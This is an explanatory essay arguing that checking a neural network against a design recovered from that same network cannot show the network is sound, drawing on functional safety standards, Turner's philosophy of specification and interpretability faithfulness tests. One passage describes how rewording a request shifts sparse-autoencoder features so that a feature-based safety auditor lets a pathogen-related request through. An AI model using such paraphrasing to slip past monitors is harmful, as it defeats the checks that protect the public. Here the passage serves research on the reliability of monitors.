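# Circularity in verifying an AI model against a design recovered from the same model

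## What verification compares, and what a trained model lacks

In engineering, verification means checking that a system agrees with its specification, a statement of what the system must do or be. Nobody writes such a statement for the inner workings of a neural network, and one proposal is to obtain it from the network itself. Suppose a team has trained a network to find pedestrians in images from a car's camera. The engineers examine the trained network and work out how it decides. Some internal signals respond to upright shapes, others to a pair of legs, and a later stage adds these up and reports a person when the total is high enough. The engineers write up this mechanism as a design document, run the network on thousands of new images, and report a pass because its internal signals match the document. The network may be as it ought to be, or the team may only have described it well,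 since a network that overlooks people in wheelchairs because their legs do not form the usual pattern could earn the same pass.

The team's document is a recovered design, a description of how a finished system works obtained by analysing that system. Engineers ordinarily verify a system against an intended design, which describes the structure and behaviour that the people responsible decided the system should have and is not derived from the finished system. Safety engineering has established practices for producing intended designs, and these practices show what a trained network lacks.

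### From need to code and back

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that covers equipment people rely on to protect them from injury. Its general standard for electronic and programmable equipment is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, and ISO 26262 is the counterpart for road vehicles. Both standards represent development as a V. Engineers work down the left arm from identifying the need to writing the code, then up the right arm through a series of tests.

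When programmers write a pedestrian detector by hand, they start from the need for the car not to run people over. Analysts list the hazards, such as the car failing to brake for someone in the road, and set a safety goal for each one. Under ISO 26262, they also grade each hazard from A to D, with D for the highest risk, and the grade determines how rigorous the testing and documentation must be. The safety requirements derived from each goal inherit that grade. A requirement specifies what the software must do, such as report any person within forty metres in under a fifth of a second. The design specifies how the software will do it, first as an architecture of components and the data that pass between them, then as a plan for each component. Programmers then write the code, which is the implementation.

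On the way up, testers compare each unit of code with its unit design, the assembled components with the architecture, and the whole software with the safety requirements. These documents are all on the left arm and were written before the code. When the code and a document disagree, testers presume that the code is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* quotes the philosopher Turner, who holds that a text becomes a specification when people give it "correctness jurisdiction over an artefact". Engineers also keep two-way traceability links between each requirement and the parts of the design that meet it, so that a reviewer can find out why a component is there.

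Requirements alone would not be enough for verification. Many designs can satisfy the same requirement, and behavioural tests cover only the inputs that somebody thought to try. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said in 1969 that testing shows the presence of bugs, not their absence. A design helps engineers reason about the inputs they never tried, which is much of the reason to want one for a neural network.

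### Verification and validation

Lecture notes from the University of Bremen give the usual slogans, in which verification means checking whether the team built the system right and validation means checking whether it built the right system. In common usage, verification compares a system with its specification, while validation checks that the specification, or the system, meets the real need.

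Standards separate verification from validation less neatly. The textbook chapter *Verification and Validation (V&V)* reports that in the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, verification means showing that the outputs of each phase meet the objectives and requirements set for it, given that phase's inputs. Validation means showing that the system satisfies its safety requirements specification, which many engineers would call verification too. The chapter criticizes these definitions for leaving no word for software that fulfils its requirements specification but acts wrongly in circumstances the specification overlooked. For example, if the people who wrote "pedestrian" had only walkers in mind, a detector that ignores wheelchairs could pass every comparison with the documents, and only a return to the need itself would be likely to expose the gap.

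Machine learning adds a third sense of "validation". The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), which reproduces the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, warns that machine-learning practitioners use the word for a step within training, where they check whether the model has converged and training can stop. A model that passes this step may still be unfit for use.

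### What training leaves out

A neural network is a long sequence of simple arithmetic operations, and what it does depends on the numbers in them, its weights, of which a large model has many billions. People choose the architecture (how many layers of operations, connected in what way), the training data, and the objective, a formula that scores how far the network's outputs are from the wanted ones. An algorithm finds the weights. If *w* stands for all the weights and *L*(*w*) for the score, with lower being better, then each step of training replaces *w* by

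*w* − *η*∇*L*(*w*),

where the gradient ∇*L*(*w*) records how the score would respond to a slight change in each weight and *η* is a small step size. The algorithm repeats this a great many times. At no step does a person decide how the network should tell a pedestrian from a lamp post. "We specify how models learn, but not what they learn", as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, put it.

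A very small case makes the gap plain. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, recall a little transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, that researchers trained on modular addition: given *a* and *b*, return the remainder when *a* + *b* is divided by a fixed number *p*. A person would add and wrap around, as on a clock face. The network had learned to use waves. It turned each number into sines and cosines at a handful of frequencies and combined these by the standard trigonometric identities. In effect it scored every candidate answer *c* by

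cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*)

for several whole numbers *k*. With *p* prime and *k* not a multiple of it, that expression reaches its maximum of 1 only when *c* is the right remainder. Wrong answers can come close at one frequency, but they do badly at others, so the correct answer stands out in the sum. The researchers understood this strategy only in retrospect. The requirement in this case was complete and exact before training began, and still nobody had designed the method.

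The requirements are usually missing too, or at least badly incomplete. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019), which uses automated driving as its example, lists the lack of a requirements specification and the lack of a design specification as separate characteristics of machine-learning models. It finds that the missing requirements and a lack of robustness do the most damage to conventional quality assessment. Even a perfect design would therefore supply only one of the two missing specifications. The Bureau of Indian Standards document describes the pedestrian problem in almost the same way. The goal "detect all pedestrians on the road" is easy to write down, but it is hard to define every case it should cover, and the document gives a person in a wheelchair as an example of a difficult case.

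Engineers deliberately choose a network's architecture and draw diagrams of it, which the same document accepts as a structured description. The document also finds that ordinary coding standards suit the software libraries that run a network, but that applying them to the model itself is "very difficult". The architecture diagram is not a full design for the trained model, because it fits the network equally well before training, when the network detects nothing. A working pedestrian detector differs from a random one only in its weights, which the diagram does not describe.

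A trained model has training data and an objective in place of a written specification, so a reviewer has no individual statements to trace a behaviour back to. Safety measures are also no longer separable. In conventional software, an engineer can add a remedy for one hazard and test it more or less on its own, but adding training images of wheelchair users may also change how a network handles cyclists. Testers of ordinary software draw some tests from the structure of the problem and others from the structure of the code, and a modest number of tests can cover a lot because the two structures roughly correspond. A trained network mostly lacks that correspondence, so the same number of tests covers less.

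### Reverse engineering, from programs to networks

If nobody wrote the design, someone may be able to work it out afterwards. Engineers have long done this with other people's hardware, often to copy it. For software, Elliot Chikofsky and James Cross gave the standard definition in 1990, and the IEEE-CS Technical Council on Software Engineering's *Reengineering & Reverse Engineering Terminology* preserves it. Reverse engineering is the process of analysing a system to identify its components and how they relate, and to create representations of it in another form or at a higher level of abstraction. It does not change the system. Forward engineering is the ordinary process of moving from an abstract design to a working system.

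Within reverse engineering, the taxonomy separates redocumentation from design recovery. Redocumentation gives human readers another view of what is already in the code, such as a chart of which routines call which. Design recovery tries to establish what the parts are for, which the code alone does not show. *New Frontiers of Reverse Engineering* (Canfora and Di Penta, 2007) explains that design recovery draws on existing documentation, experts' knowledge and any other available source. This is reasonable for an old payroll program, since somebody designed it and may have left notes or still be available to answer questions. Nobody has such notes for a network's weights, and the word "recovered" is inexact here because there was no earlier design.

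Mechanistic interpretability applies reverse engineering to neural networks to try to find out which computations the weights carry out. Sharkey and colleagues divide the work into decomposing the network into parts, describing what each part does, and validating the descriptions. They use "validation" in yet another sense, to mean testing the researchers' hypotheses against the network. When the two disagree, the researchers improve the decomposition or the hypotheses, whereas an engineer with a specification would repair the network.

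The right parts of a network are hard to find. Some neurons, the individual units whose activity the network computes, have a clear role. Barez and colleagues describe early studies of text-processing networks in which researchers found neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. But many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Attention heads, the components of a transformer that move information between positions in a text, do too, and whole layers appear to be too coarse a unit. Researchers therefore look for features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, typically as a pattern of activity spread over many neurons or, geometrically, a direction in the space of possible activity. A circuit is a group of features, and the weighted connections through which some of them influence others, that together perform a recognisable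 computation. In the pedestrian network, the features for legs and upright shapes and the "person" signal that they feed would make up a circuit.

One common tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train on the activity of the first. It rewrites the activity *x* at some point in the network as a sum,

*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …,

where *b* is a constant, each *d* is a fixed direction that stands for a candidate feature, and each *f* says how strongly that feature is present for the input at hand. Training penalises the sum for using many features at once, so only a few of a very long list are active on any one input, and a person can look at the inputs that switch a feature on and try to name it. By mid-2024 researchers were using sparse autoencoders to extract features from models with billions of parameters.

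A sparse autoencoder shows what the network represents at one point, but not how the network computes the next representation from it. A transcoder approximates that computation by learning to predict a layer's output from the layer's input, also using a small number of active features. Researchers can therefore put it in the layer's place, and doing this throughout the model produces a replacement network whose steps a person can follow, at least in part. The replacement only approximates the original. A recovered design's faithfulness is how closely it matches what the system computes, and much of the technical effort in the field goes into raising it.

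Safety engineers have a reason to hope that the effort succeeds. The Bureau of Indian Standards document sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I under existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, and for Class III no adequate methods were known when the document appeared. Deep networks more likely belong in Class II or III, but according to the document, a model whose behaviour became completely explainable to humans could in theory count as Class I. The class matters because the draft scope for the new edition of IEC 61508's first part, posted by the British standards body BSI, covers Class I outright but Class II only in combination with the extra requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440. That specification is unfinished, and its third part, on examples of application, was a committee draft in April 2026. The new edition of IEC 61508's software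 part is further along, with a voting deadline of 13 November (IEC 2026), but is not yet published.

A good enough explanation of a network might let engineers treat it much like ordinary software, with a design to verify against. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards document, an account of the middle layers cannot justify a claim of safety by itself, because unexplained processes in other layers may invalidate it. Better tools may eventually solve that problem, but it isn't clear that they would solve the one in the pedestrian team's report, where the design came from the network under test. It remains to be settled whether a recovered design, however complete and faithful, can serve as a specification for the model it came from and, if it cannot, what people must supply from elsewhere.

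## A description and a specification can have the same content

A design recovered from a network could match, word for word, a design that someone intended for it, so the wording doesn't determine whether a text has authority over a system. People give a text that authority. Turner (2020) shows in *Computational Intention* that people can use the same formula either as a program's specification or as a theory of what the program does.

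### One formula, two uses

Turner's example is the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers, the largest number that divides both without remainder. For 48 and 18 it is 6. If *z* ∣ *x* means that *z* divides *x*, the definition is

Gcd(*x*, *y*, *z*) ⇔ (*z* ∣ *x*) ∧ (*z* ∣ *y*) ∧ ∀*w* ((*w* ∣ *x* ∧ *w* ∣ *y*) → *w* ≤ *z*).

The formula means that *z* divides both numbers and no larger number *w* does. Mathematicians can study it without thinking about computers, and at that stage it isn't a specification of anything.

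The program is Euclid's ancient method, which Turner writes in a small programming language called WHILE. Its steps amount to these:

1. Divide *x* by *y* and call the remainder *r*.
2. If *r* is 0, print *y* and stop.
3. Otherwise put *y* in the place of *x* and *r* in the place of *y*, and go back to step 1.

Given 48 and 18, the program divides 48 by 18 and gets a remainder of 12. It then divides 18 by 12, which leaves 6, and 12 by 6, which leaves 0, and prints 6.

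Now suppose a programmer takes the formula as the specification of this program. The two agree if

∀*x* ∀*y* ∀*z* (P(*x*, *y*, *z*) → Gcd(*x*, *y*, *z*)),

where P(*x*, *y*, *z*) means that the program, given *x* and *y*, returns *z*. Any answer the program returns must be the greatest common divisor. (A program that ran forever would also satisfy the condition, since it would never return a wrong answer.) If the programmer treats the program as a mathematical object, a proof can establish the condition. More often programmers run the program and look at the results. The claim is then about a physical device, which no proof can settle, and each run also tests the compiler, the operating system and the hardware.

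Suppose the programmer makes a mistake in step 2, so that the program prints *x* instead of *y*. Given 48 and 18, it prints 12, which does not divide 18. The programmer corrects step 2 and leaves the formula unchanged.

Turner then imagines someone who doesn't know the WHILE language finding the program scribbled on a piece of paper. The finder looks for an implementation online, runs the program on a series of inputs, and guesses that it computes the greatest common divisor. The formula and the condition for agreement are the same as before. But if the scribbled version contained the slip and printed 12, the finder would conclude that the guess was wrong and look for another formula that fits the program, because the finder has no reason to correct the program.

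### Which one gets revised

Turner's two cases provide a test for any document that describes a system. If people change the system when it doesn't match the document, the document is a specification. If they change the document instead, it is a theory, or in plainer terms a description. Turner calls this the direction of governance, meaning whether the document governs the system or the reverse.

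The test needs one refinement, because people do revise specifications. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Turner regards his account as an idealization. Engineers may amend a specification because physical laws or costs rule out the system it describes, or because it misstates what the clients wanted. These reasons all lie outside the system. If people amend a document merely because the system does something else, they are treating it as a theory, at least on that occasion. The same people may switch between treating a document as a specification and treating it as a theory during a project.

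The engineer Edward Lee describes such a change over his career in *Modeling in Engineering and Science*, published in Communications of the ACM. In 1978 he was programming robots that moved blood samples around a hospital laboratory. He controlled their timing by counting instructions, each of which took the processor between four and eleven clock cycles. His program specified when each valve should open, and if the processor had missed those times, the processor would have been at fault. By 2018 processors ran about a thousand times faster, but their timing had become so hard to predict that he had to model it. If a program ran faster than expected and two events happened in the wrong order, his model was now at fault. Lee calls these two uses of models "mirror images of one another", and says that in his experience scientists and engineers usually don't know which one they are doing.

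### Whether the difference is only verbal

A sceptic could reply that "theory" and "specification" are two names for one thing, since the condition for agreement is identical in both of Turner's cases. Two sources partly support this. *Principle of Uniform Mood*, teaching material from the University of Washington, advises writers to separate statements of what is already so from statements of what the software should bring about, but observes that if the software works, both kinds "will hold as facts". Yaghmaie (2021), in *Scientific Modeling Versus Engineering Modeling*, concludes that scientific and engineering models do not differ in how they represent their targets. Usage cannot settle the matter either, because Partridge and Galton (1995), in *The Specification of 'Specification'*, found no single agreed meaning of the word that stands up to scrutiny.

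The sceptic is right that nobody could tell a theory from a specification by studying the document, the system and the match between them. The difference lies in how people use the document, which affects what they correct when it doesn't match the system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* retells an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man shops for groceries with a list from his wife, and a detective follows him, writing down everything he buys. At the checkout the two lists are identical. But if there were coffee in the trolley and tea on both lists, the husband would have to go back for tea, while the detective would have to change "tea" to "coffee" on his list.

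Even when nothing has gone wrong, a match with one list is evidence of something different from a match with the other. If the trolley matches the wife's list, that is evidence that the husband shopped properly. A match with the detective's list is evidence only that the detective watched carefully, whether or not the husband bought what he should have. Similarly, a match between a network and a theory of it is evidence for the theory. To count the match in the network's favour, an engineer needs a reason to treat the theory as a standard the network had to meet.

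Putting "specification" on the title page of a circuit description and "shall" in every sentence does not make it a specification, because the words alone do not bind the people who maintain the network. The same problem arises with promises. The philosopher Cohen argued in 1964 that the meaning of "I promise to read that novel" guarantees that whoever utters it has promised. The entry on speech acts answers with the case of someone who says such a sentence while asleep, who has promised nothing even though the sentence has its usual meaning.

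### A circuit, a manual and a standard

Like the detective, interpretability researchers who describe a circuit normally correct the description when it disagrees with the network. If the pedestrian team's document predicts that the network will miss a person in a wheelchair, but the network detects one in some images, the researchers will look for a feature they had overlooked, perhaps one that responds to wheels below a face, and add it to the document. If the network misses a walker whom the document says it should catch, they will probably conclude that the threshold in their description is too low. They revise the document in both cases, although only the second error could hurt anyone. The document is therefore a theory, and when the team reports that the network "passed", it is using an engineer's word for a result about the accuracy of its own description.

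A user manual written after release usually starts as a description. A technical writer tries each menu, records what happens, and corrects the manual when readers find mistakes. Some manuals gain more authority. In *The meaning of requirements*, Jackson (1997) says programmers can rely on a computer's programming manual for what each instruction does, because the computer's makers have built it carefully enough for the description to hold. If a chip put a value in the wrong register, its users would complain about the chip rather than the manual. A manual's status therefore depends on whether the manufacturer treats a departure from it as a fault in the product, not on when the manual was written.

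Published standards can also begin as descriptions of a product. The spreadsheet program Lotus 1-2-3 treated 1900 as a leap year, which it was not. Microsoft's *Excel incorrectly assumes that the year 1900 is a leap year* explains that this made leap years easier for the program to handle and did almost no harm. Microsoft gave Excel the same assumption so that it could share Lotus's system of numbering days, and as a result Excel reports the wrong day of the week for dates before March 1900. PC Gamer's *today i learned that excel incorrectly assumes 1900 was a leap year* reports that Office Open XML, the published standard for Microsoft's document formats, later made the behaviour a requirement. Excel's old behaviour thus became a specification for other companies' products, and a new spreadsheet program that uses the same numbering of days but gives 1900 its proper 365 days does not conform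 to the standard. Durusau's *3.3.3 Date and DateTime* quotes draft text for the rival OpenDocument standard that calls the same assumption "a known defect".

A standards committee can start from existing products and still find fault with them. The committee that standardized the C programming language had a charter to standardize existing practice. Compiler makers had been adding names to the language as they pleased, so a program that compiled under one release might not compile under the next. The committee decided to restrict such additions. Xinuos' *Balancing Process* gives this decision as the main reason most C compilers would be only "almost conforming". Although the compilers had supplied much of the standard's content, most of them would need changes to conform to it fully.

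### Adopting a description as a specification

The same text can therefore begin as a theory and end as a specification. Turner gives the example of an ordinary software project, which starts with analysts interviewing the clients, forming a theory of what they want, and revising it whenever it turns out to be wrong. Once the theory is stable, the developers adopt it as the specification, and from then on a mismatch is treated as a fault in the software. Turner borrows a phrase from Ludwig Wittgenstein and says that an empirical statement is "hardened into a rule". The theory in this example is about the clients' demands, and the software does not exist yet, whereas a recovered design is a theory of the same system that it would later serve as the specification for.

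Turner (2013), in *Programming Languages as Technical Artifacts*, has an example closer to that situation. A walker notices that some coloured stones in a field change colour with the temperature. Each colour can stand for a state of a computer memory with two locations: red for 0 and 0, blue for 0 and 1, green for 1 and 0, and yellow for 1 and 1. At one temperature, red stones turn blue, green stones turn yellow, and the others stay as they are. The instruction "set the second location to 1" would have the same effect on the memory. Three other temperatures correspond to the three other instructions for setting a location to 0 or 1. The walker forms the theory that the stones work as a simple memory, which a red stone that stayed red at the first temperature would refute. Then the walker decides to use the stones as a memory. After that, a red stone that stays red at that temperature is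 a faulty component, although the stones themselves have not changed.

The walker needed nobody's permission, but whoever adopts the document as the specification of a safety-related product must have the authority to do so. The entry on speech acts gives the example of a passer-by who declares the liner QEII to be the *Noam Chomsky*. The ship keeps its name because the passer-by has no right to change it. Researchers who declare their circuit description to be the specification of a car's pedestrian detector are in much the same position, unless the people responsible for the car agree to be bound by it.

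Those people also need a reason to think that the content is right. Primiero, reviewing a book by Turner, points out that a design has to meet a correctness requirement of its own, besides setting one for the implementation. Jackson gives this a definite form. Let *R* be the requirement, a condition that the customer wants to hold in the world, *E* the relevant facts about the world, and *S* the specification of the machine's behaviour where it meets the world. The specification is adequate if the requirement follows from the other two:

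*E*, *S* ⊢ *R*.

In the pedestrian case, *R* is that the car does not run people over. Suppose *S*, taken from the recovered design, has the detector report upright figures with two visible legs. *E* includes the fact that some people in the road use wheelchairs, so *R* does not follow, even if *S* describes the network accurately. An engineer can discover this only by knowing about roads and the people on them. Aircraft certification likewise relies on experts who know the product's purpose when developers recover requirements from code.

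Regular behaviour is sometimes a good reason for adopting a rule. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ludwig Wittgenstein* quotes his comparison with building a road across the moors by first sending people across to see which way they naturally go, then building the road there. This works because the road is for the walkers, and their route is evidence of what suits them. A network's reliance on legs, however, is not evidence that this reliance suits pedestrians.

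Finally, the adopters must be willing and able to change the system. A manufacturer that announces a specification but rewrites it after every mismatch still has only a theory of how the system behaves. Lee describes engineers who accept the timing of commercial processors as if they had found the processors in nature. His remedy was to design processors with controllable timing, using a modest amount of extra hardware, so that engineers could specify timing again. The equivalent for a neural network is to retrain it or edit its weights, and either may disturb behaviour that was satisfactory. A team unwilling to take that risk should probably keep calling its document a description.

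Even adoption that meets all these conditions can't show that the system was right beforehand. In a lecture that the encyclopedia quotes, Wittgenstein supposes that 90 per cent of trainees do a calculation one way, and a teacher then makes that the right way. "Now there is a right and wrong", he says. "Before there was not." The trainees who had already done it that way were not obeying the rule, because there was no rule to obey. But the pedestrian detector could be wrong even without a specification, because people in wheelchairs needed the car to stop whether or not anyone had written one. Adopting the recovered design therefore doesn't make the network's earlier failures to detect them correct.

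Turner (2013) argues that if a machine's actual behaviour determined what multiplication meant, a machine that answered 16 to 13 × 74 would be right, although the product is 962. Any implementation would be "vacuously correct", because there would be no independent requirement for it to fail. Turner is arguing against the idea that hardware can fix the meaning of a programming language, but the same reasoning applies to a network judged only against a faithful description of what it already does. Similarly, Excel treated 1900 as a leap year before that rule was written into a standard, and its calendar was wrong both before and after.

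## The circularity argument and what the comparison still tests

Turner's objection to the machine that answers 16 to 13 × 74 also applies when engineers check a network against a design recovered from it. Laid out in steps, the argument is this:

1. Analysts work out the recovered design from the model alone.
2. If they do this correctly, the recovered design reproduces the model's defects along with everything else the model does.
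3. So a defective model matches its recovered design as surely as a sound model matches its own.
4. So a match is no evidence that the model is sound.

A defect here is any way the model falls short of what the people responsible for it intended or needed, whether or not they wrote it down. The argument is easiest to check on a model small enough to test on every possible input.

### An alarm that sounds too late

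Suppose an alarm should sound whenever a sensor reads 70 degrees or above. The sensor gives whole numbers from 0 to 99, so there are 100 possible inputs. Engineers train a model on past readings, but it sounds the alarm at 75 or above, perhaps because the training data contained few readings in the low seventies. Analysts who have never seen the intended rule then study the model's weights. They find that it compares each reading with 75, and they accurately describe the model's rule as "sound the alarm at 75 or above".

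When the engineers run the model on all 100 readings, every result matches the recovered design. But five results, at readings 70 through 74, violate the intended rule because the alarm should sound and doesn't.

Suppose the analysts had mistakenly written "76 or above". The comparison would give one mismatch, at 75, where the model sounds the alarm but the document predicts silence. The analysts would go back to the weights, find their mistake and correct the document rather than the model, because the document is meant to describe the model.

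| Rule compared with the model | Mismatches in 100 readings | What people correct |
|---|---|---|
| Exact recovered design: 75 or above | 0 | Nothing |
| Mistaken recovered design: 76 or above | 1 (at 75) | The document |
| Intended rule: 70 or above | 5 (at 70 to 74) | The model |

The analysts might also have assumed at first that the model worked properly and written "70 or above". That draft would differ from the model at exactly the five readings where the model fails. But analysts who want an accurate description of the model would treat the five mismatches as their own mistake and change 70 to 75. The document would then match the model but no longer contain the right threshold.

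In symbols, let *M*(*x*) be what the model does with the reading *x*, *R*(*x*) what the recovered design predicts, and *I*(*x*) what the intended rule requires. Verification asks whether

*M*(*x*) = *I*(*x*)

for every *x*, while the team with the recovered design asks whether *M*(*x*) = *R*(*x*). If the recovery is exact, *R*(*x*) is the same as *M*(*x*), and the team's question becomes whether *M*(*x*) = *M*(*x*). The answer is yes for any model at all, including one that never sounds the alarm.

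### Where the argument could fail

In practice, analysts rarely work from the model alone. They know roughly what it is for, and they name its parts in ordinary words. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) reports that the usual way to name a feature is to have another language model summarise the inputs that activate it. Suppose the feature for pairs of legs in the pedestrian network gets the label "pedestrian" this way, because nearly all the images that activated it showed people walking. The label also covers wheelchair users, whom the feature does not detect. If the team then tries an image of a wheelchair user, it will find a mismatch that this time does point to a defect in the network.

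The ordinary meaning of "pedestrian", which nobody had obtained from the network, exposed the defect. The label gives the document some independence, because the document could be right where the network is wrong if it does not share the source of the error. So the first premise is not strictly true of every recovered design. But the team got this independence by accident, and a more careful analyst would remove it by changing the label to "pair of legs".

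The second premise assumes a correct recovery, but real recoveries simplify. Suppose the alarm model starts at 75 but stays silent at exactly 88. Analysts who summarise it as "75 or above" will get a mismatch at 88, and anyone who investigates will probably suspect a fault, because there is no obvious reason for an alarm to skip one temperature. A simplified description can expose irregular defects like this one, but not the wrong threshold, which is regular. The analysts also need to know what alarms are for before they can call the silence at 88 a failure rather than add it to the document as an exception. A team that accepts 99 matches in 100 as a good fit may never investigate the mismatch.

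Concluding from this that defective and sound models are equally likely to pass requires the further assumption that defective models are no harder to describe. If defects usually made a model's workings messier, a clean recovery would be a mildly good sign. The alarm example doesn't support this, since a threshold of 75 is as easy to describe as one of 70. In the pedestrian example, the defective model may even be easier to describe, since looking for two legs is probably simpler than a method that also handles wheelchairs, prams and people who have fallen over.

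Some evidence suggests that good descriptions do not require a working model. Ladner and Althoff cite a 2026 result by Heap and colleagues, who trained sparse autoencoders on language models whose weights were still random. The resulting feature descriptions received automated scores similar to those for trained models. These scores apply to the labels of single features, not a whole recovered design, so the result doesn't prove the premise. However, it makes it hard to treat a well-fitting description as a sign that the network performs its task.

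### How much a pass should change the odds

Probabilities show what these qualifications amount to. Before any check, suppose that a model has a 0.30 chance of having a defect. Bayes' rule gives the chance that remains after a pass:

P(defect | pass) = P(pass | defect) P(defect) / [P(pass | defect) P(defect) + P(pass | sound) P(sound)].

For example, 300 of 1,000 models might be defective and the other 700 sound. For now, we assume no false alarms, so a sound model always passes.

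If each team compares its model with a design recovered exactly from that model, all 1,000 models pass. Of these, 300 are defective, so a model that passes still has a 0.30 chance of being defective.

Suppose the teams use an independent reference, such as an intended design, that catches 90 per cent of defects. Only 30 of the 300 defective models pass, along with the 700 sound ones, so the chance that a passing model is defective is 30/730, or about 0.04.

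Most real references are only partly independent of the model. An intended design might share the model's defect because, for example, the same people wrote it and chose the training images, and never thought of wheelchairs. Suppose this happens for 60 per cent of the 300 defective models. Those 180 all pass. The reference catches 90 per cent of the other 120, so 12 more pass. In total, 192 defective models pass along with the 700 sound ones, and the remaining chance of a defect is 192/892, or about 0.22. An exact recovered design is the limiting case, in which the reference shares every defect and the chance returns to 0.30.

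The assumption of no false alarms matters more for interpreting failures than passes. If the independent reference wrongly failed 10 per cent of the sound models, the chance of a defect after a pass would rise only from about 0.041 to 0.045. But 70 sound models would fail along with the 270 defective ones, so about 79 per cent of the models that failed would be defective, instead of all of them.

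The chance of a defect stays at 0.30 after a pass if sound and defective models pass equally often, even if the recovered design is imperfect. Suppose instead that defects make recovery harder, and that 95 per cent of sound models pass but only 80 per cent of defective ones. The chance of a defect after a pass would then be about 0.27. If the two rates were swapped, because shortcuts are easier to describe, it would be about 0.34. Calling a pass "no evidence" is therefore slightly too strong as a general claim, but these shifts are small, and without some outside standard nobody would know which way to adjust.

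### What a match does measure

The alarm comparison caught one real error, the slip from 75 to 76. It tested faithfulness, a property for which interpretability researchers have developed quite exact tests. *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024) proposes four axioms for judging whether an explanation fits a network.

Palumbo and colleagues tried the conditions on a small transformer trained on a logic problem called 2-SAT. Each input is a list of clauses such as "*x*₀ or *x*₁" and "*x*₁ or not *x*₂", and the model predicts whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. The formulas had ten clauses and at most five variables. They concluded that the model's first layer reads the clauses and its second layer in effect tries out the possible assignments, of which there are at most 32.

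The network works with numbers and the explanation with symbols, so a comparison needs a translation in each direction. An abstraction function *α* turns the network's activity at a given point into symbols, and a concretization function *γ* turns symbols back into activity. Call the network's successive parts *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on, and the corresponding steps of the explanation *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on. The conditions are these:

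- Component equivalence: a step of the explanation, starting from what the network has actually computed so far, gives the same result as the corresponding part of the network. If *z* is the network's activity just before part *i*, then *α*ᵢ(*t*ᵢ(*z*)) = *h*ᵢ(*α*ᵢ₋₁(*z*)).
- Prefix equivalence: the explanation, running from the beginning without help from the network, arrives at the same intermediate result as the network.
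- Component replaceability: when researchers take out one part of the network and put the corresponding step of the explanation in its place, using *γ* to translate the result back, the network's final output stays the same.
- Prefix replaceability: the final output also stays the same when they replace everything up to a given point.

Each condition must hold with probability at least 1 − *ε* for inputs drawn from a stated distribution, where *ε* is a small permitted error rate. The conditions on prefixes are needed because small errors can accumulate across steps. A test of single components can miss this accumulation because it gives each component correct input. Palumbo and colleagues point out that the influential analysis of the modular-addition network gave evidence about single components but not about prefixes.

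None of the four conditions involves the correct answer to a formula. Estimating *ε* requires only a set of inputs, which Palumbo and colleagues say "need not be labeled". They measured the model's correctness separately by comparing its answers with those of Z3, an existing solver that uses logical methods. The model was right on 99.76 per cent of the test formulas, which leaves roughly 1,900 errors in 800,000. A perfectly faithful explanation would repeat all of those errors and meet all four conditions with *ε* equal to zero. A flawless method for solving 2-SAT would fit less well because it would disagree with the model wherever the model is wrong.

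A test on sampled inputs can also miss disagreements on other inputs. In September 2026, Ladner and Althoff searched for such disagreements in five families of open language models: GPT-2, Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and a version of Qwen. They studied the sparse autoencoders and transcoders that researchers use as readable stand-ins for parts of these models. For each test sentence, they listed the 20 most active features, reworded the sentence, and listed the top 20 again. They measured overlap as the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either, which is 1 if the lists are identical and 0 if they share no features.

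Replacing a single word with a synonym reduced the overlap in the worst layer to between 0.27 and 0.70, depending on the model and the tool. When another language model rephrased the whole sentence, the overlap fell to between 0.05 and 0.38. The lowest figure in each range is for GPT-2's sparse autoencoder, and an overlap of 0.05 means that only about two of the 20 features remained. In one example, a safety auditor relies on such features to screen requests. The leading features for the original sentence concern growing a pathogen, so the auditor blocks the request. After a small change of wording, they concern workplace culture, and the auditor lets the request through.

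These figures don't by themselves show that the stand-ins are unfaithful, because a model may process two similar sentences differently. Ladner and Althoff found that GPT-2 changed its next-word prediction for 21 per cent of the single-synonym paraphrases, and a faithful description of the model should reflect those changes. Conversely, a stand-in that listed the same harmless features for every input would have a perfect overlap score but be useless.

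They therefore also measured the gap between the stand-in and the model directly. Take a set *H* of internal states that covers a sentence and its variants. If *F* is the computation inside the model and *T* the transcoder that imitates it, the aim is to find the smallest *δ* for which

|*F*(*z*) − *T*(*z*)| ≤ *δ* for every state *z* in *H*,

where the bars stand for the largest difference in any one coordinate. Searching for bad cases shows that *δ* must be at least a certain size, and a formal verifier, a program that proves bounds on what a network can output, shows that it need not be larger than another. For a sparse autoencoder in layer 1 of GPT-2, they proved a bound below 1, which is about as much as paraphrases changed the model's own activity there. In later layers the gap grew, and the searches confirmed that the growth was real and not merely a weakness of the proofs.

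Ladner and Althoff retrained a sparse autoencoder in layer 6 to take account of the verifier's bounds, which cut the proven gap by about 90 per cent. Even then, only two or three of the top 20 features were guaranteed to stay active under rewording, which they attribute to GPT-2's own fragility. Their guarantees cover individual layers and do not yet combine into one for the whole model. They also warn that a faithful stand-in may have no feature for something unsafe that the model represents.

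Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, obtained similar guarantees for circuits in vision networks. A verifier ordinarily takes a range of inputs and a definition of an unsafe output, and either proves that no input in the range produces such an output or reports that one might. To certify a circuit, Hadad and colleagues join a copy of it to the full network, feed both the same image, and define an unsafe output as a difference of more than *δ* between their outputs. The proof then covers every image in a continuous region around each example, not just a sample. In their experiments, circuits that other methods had found by sampling could stop matching the network after arbitrarily small changes to the image.

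The same software can thus check a pedestrian detector against a safety requirement or a circuit against the detector, depending on what its users enter as unsafe. In the second case, even a complete mathematical proof would not show whether the detector meets the safety requirement.

### Rival explanations of one network

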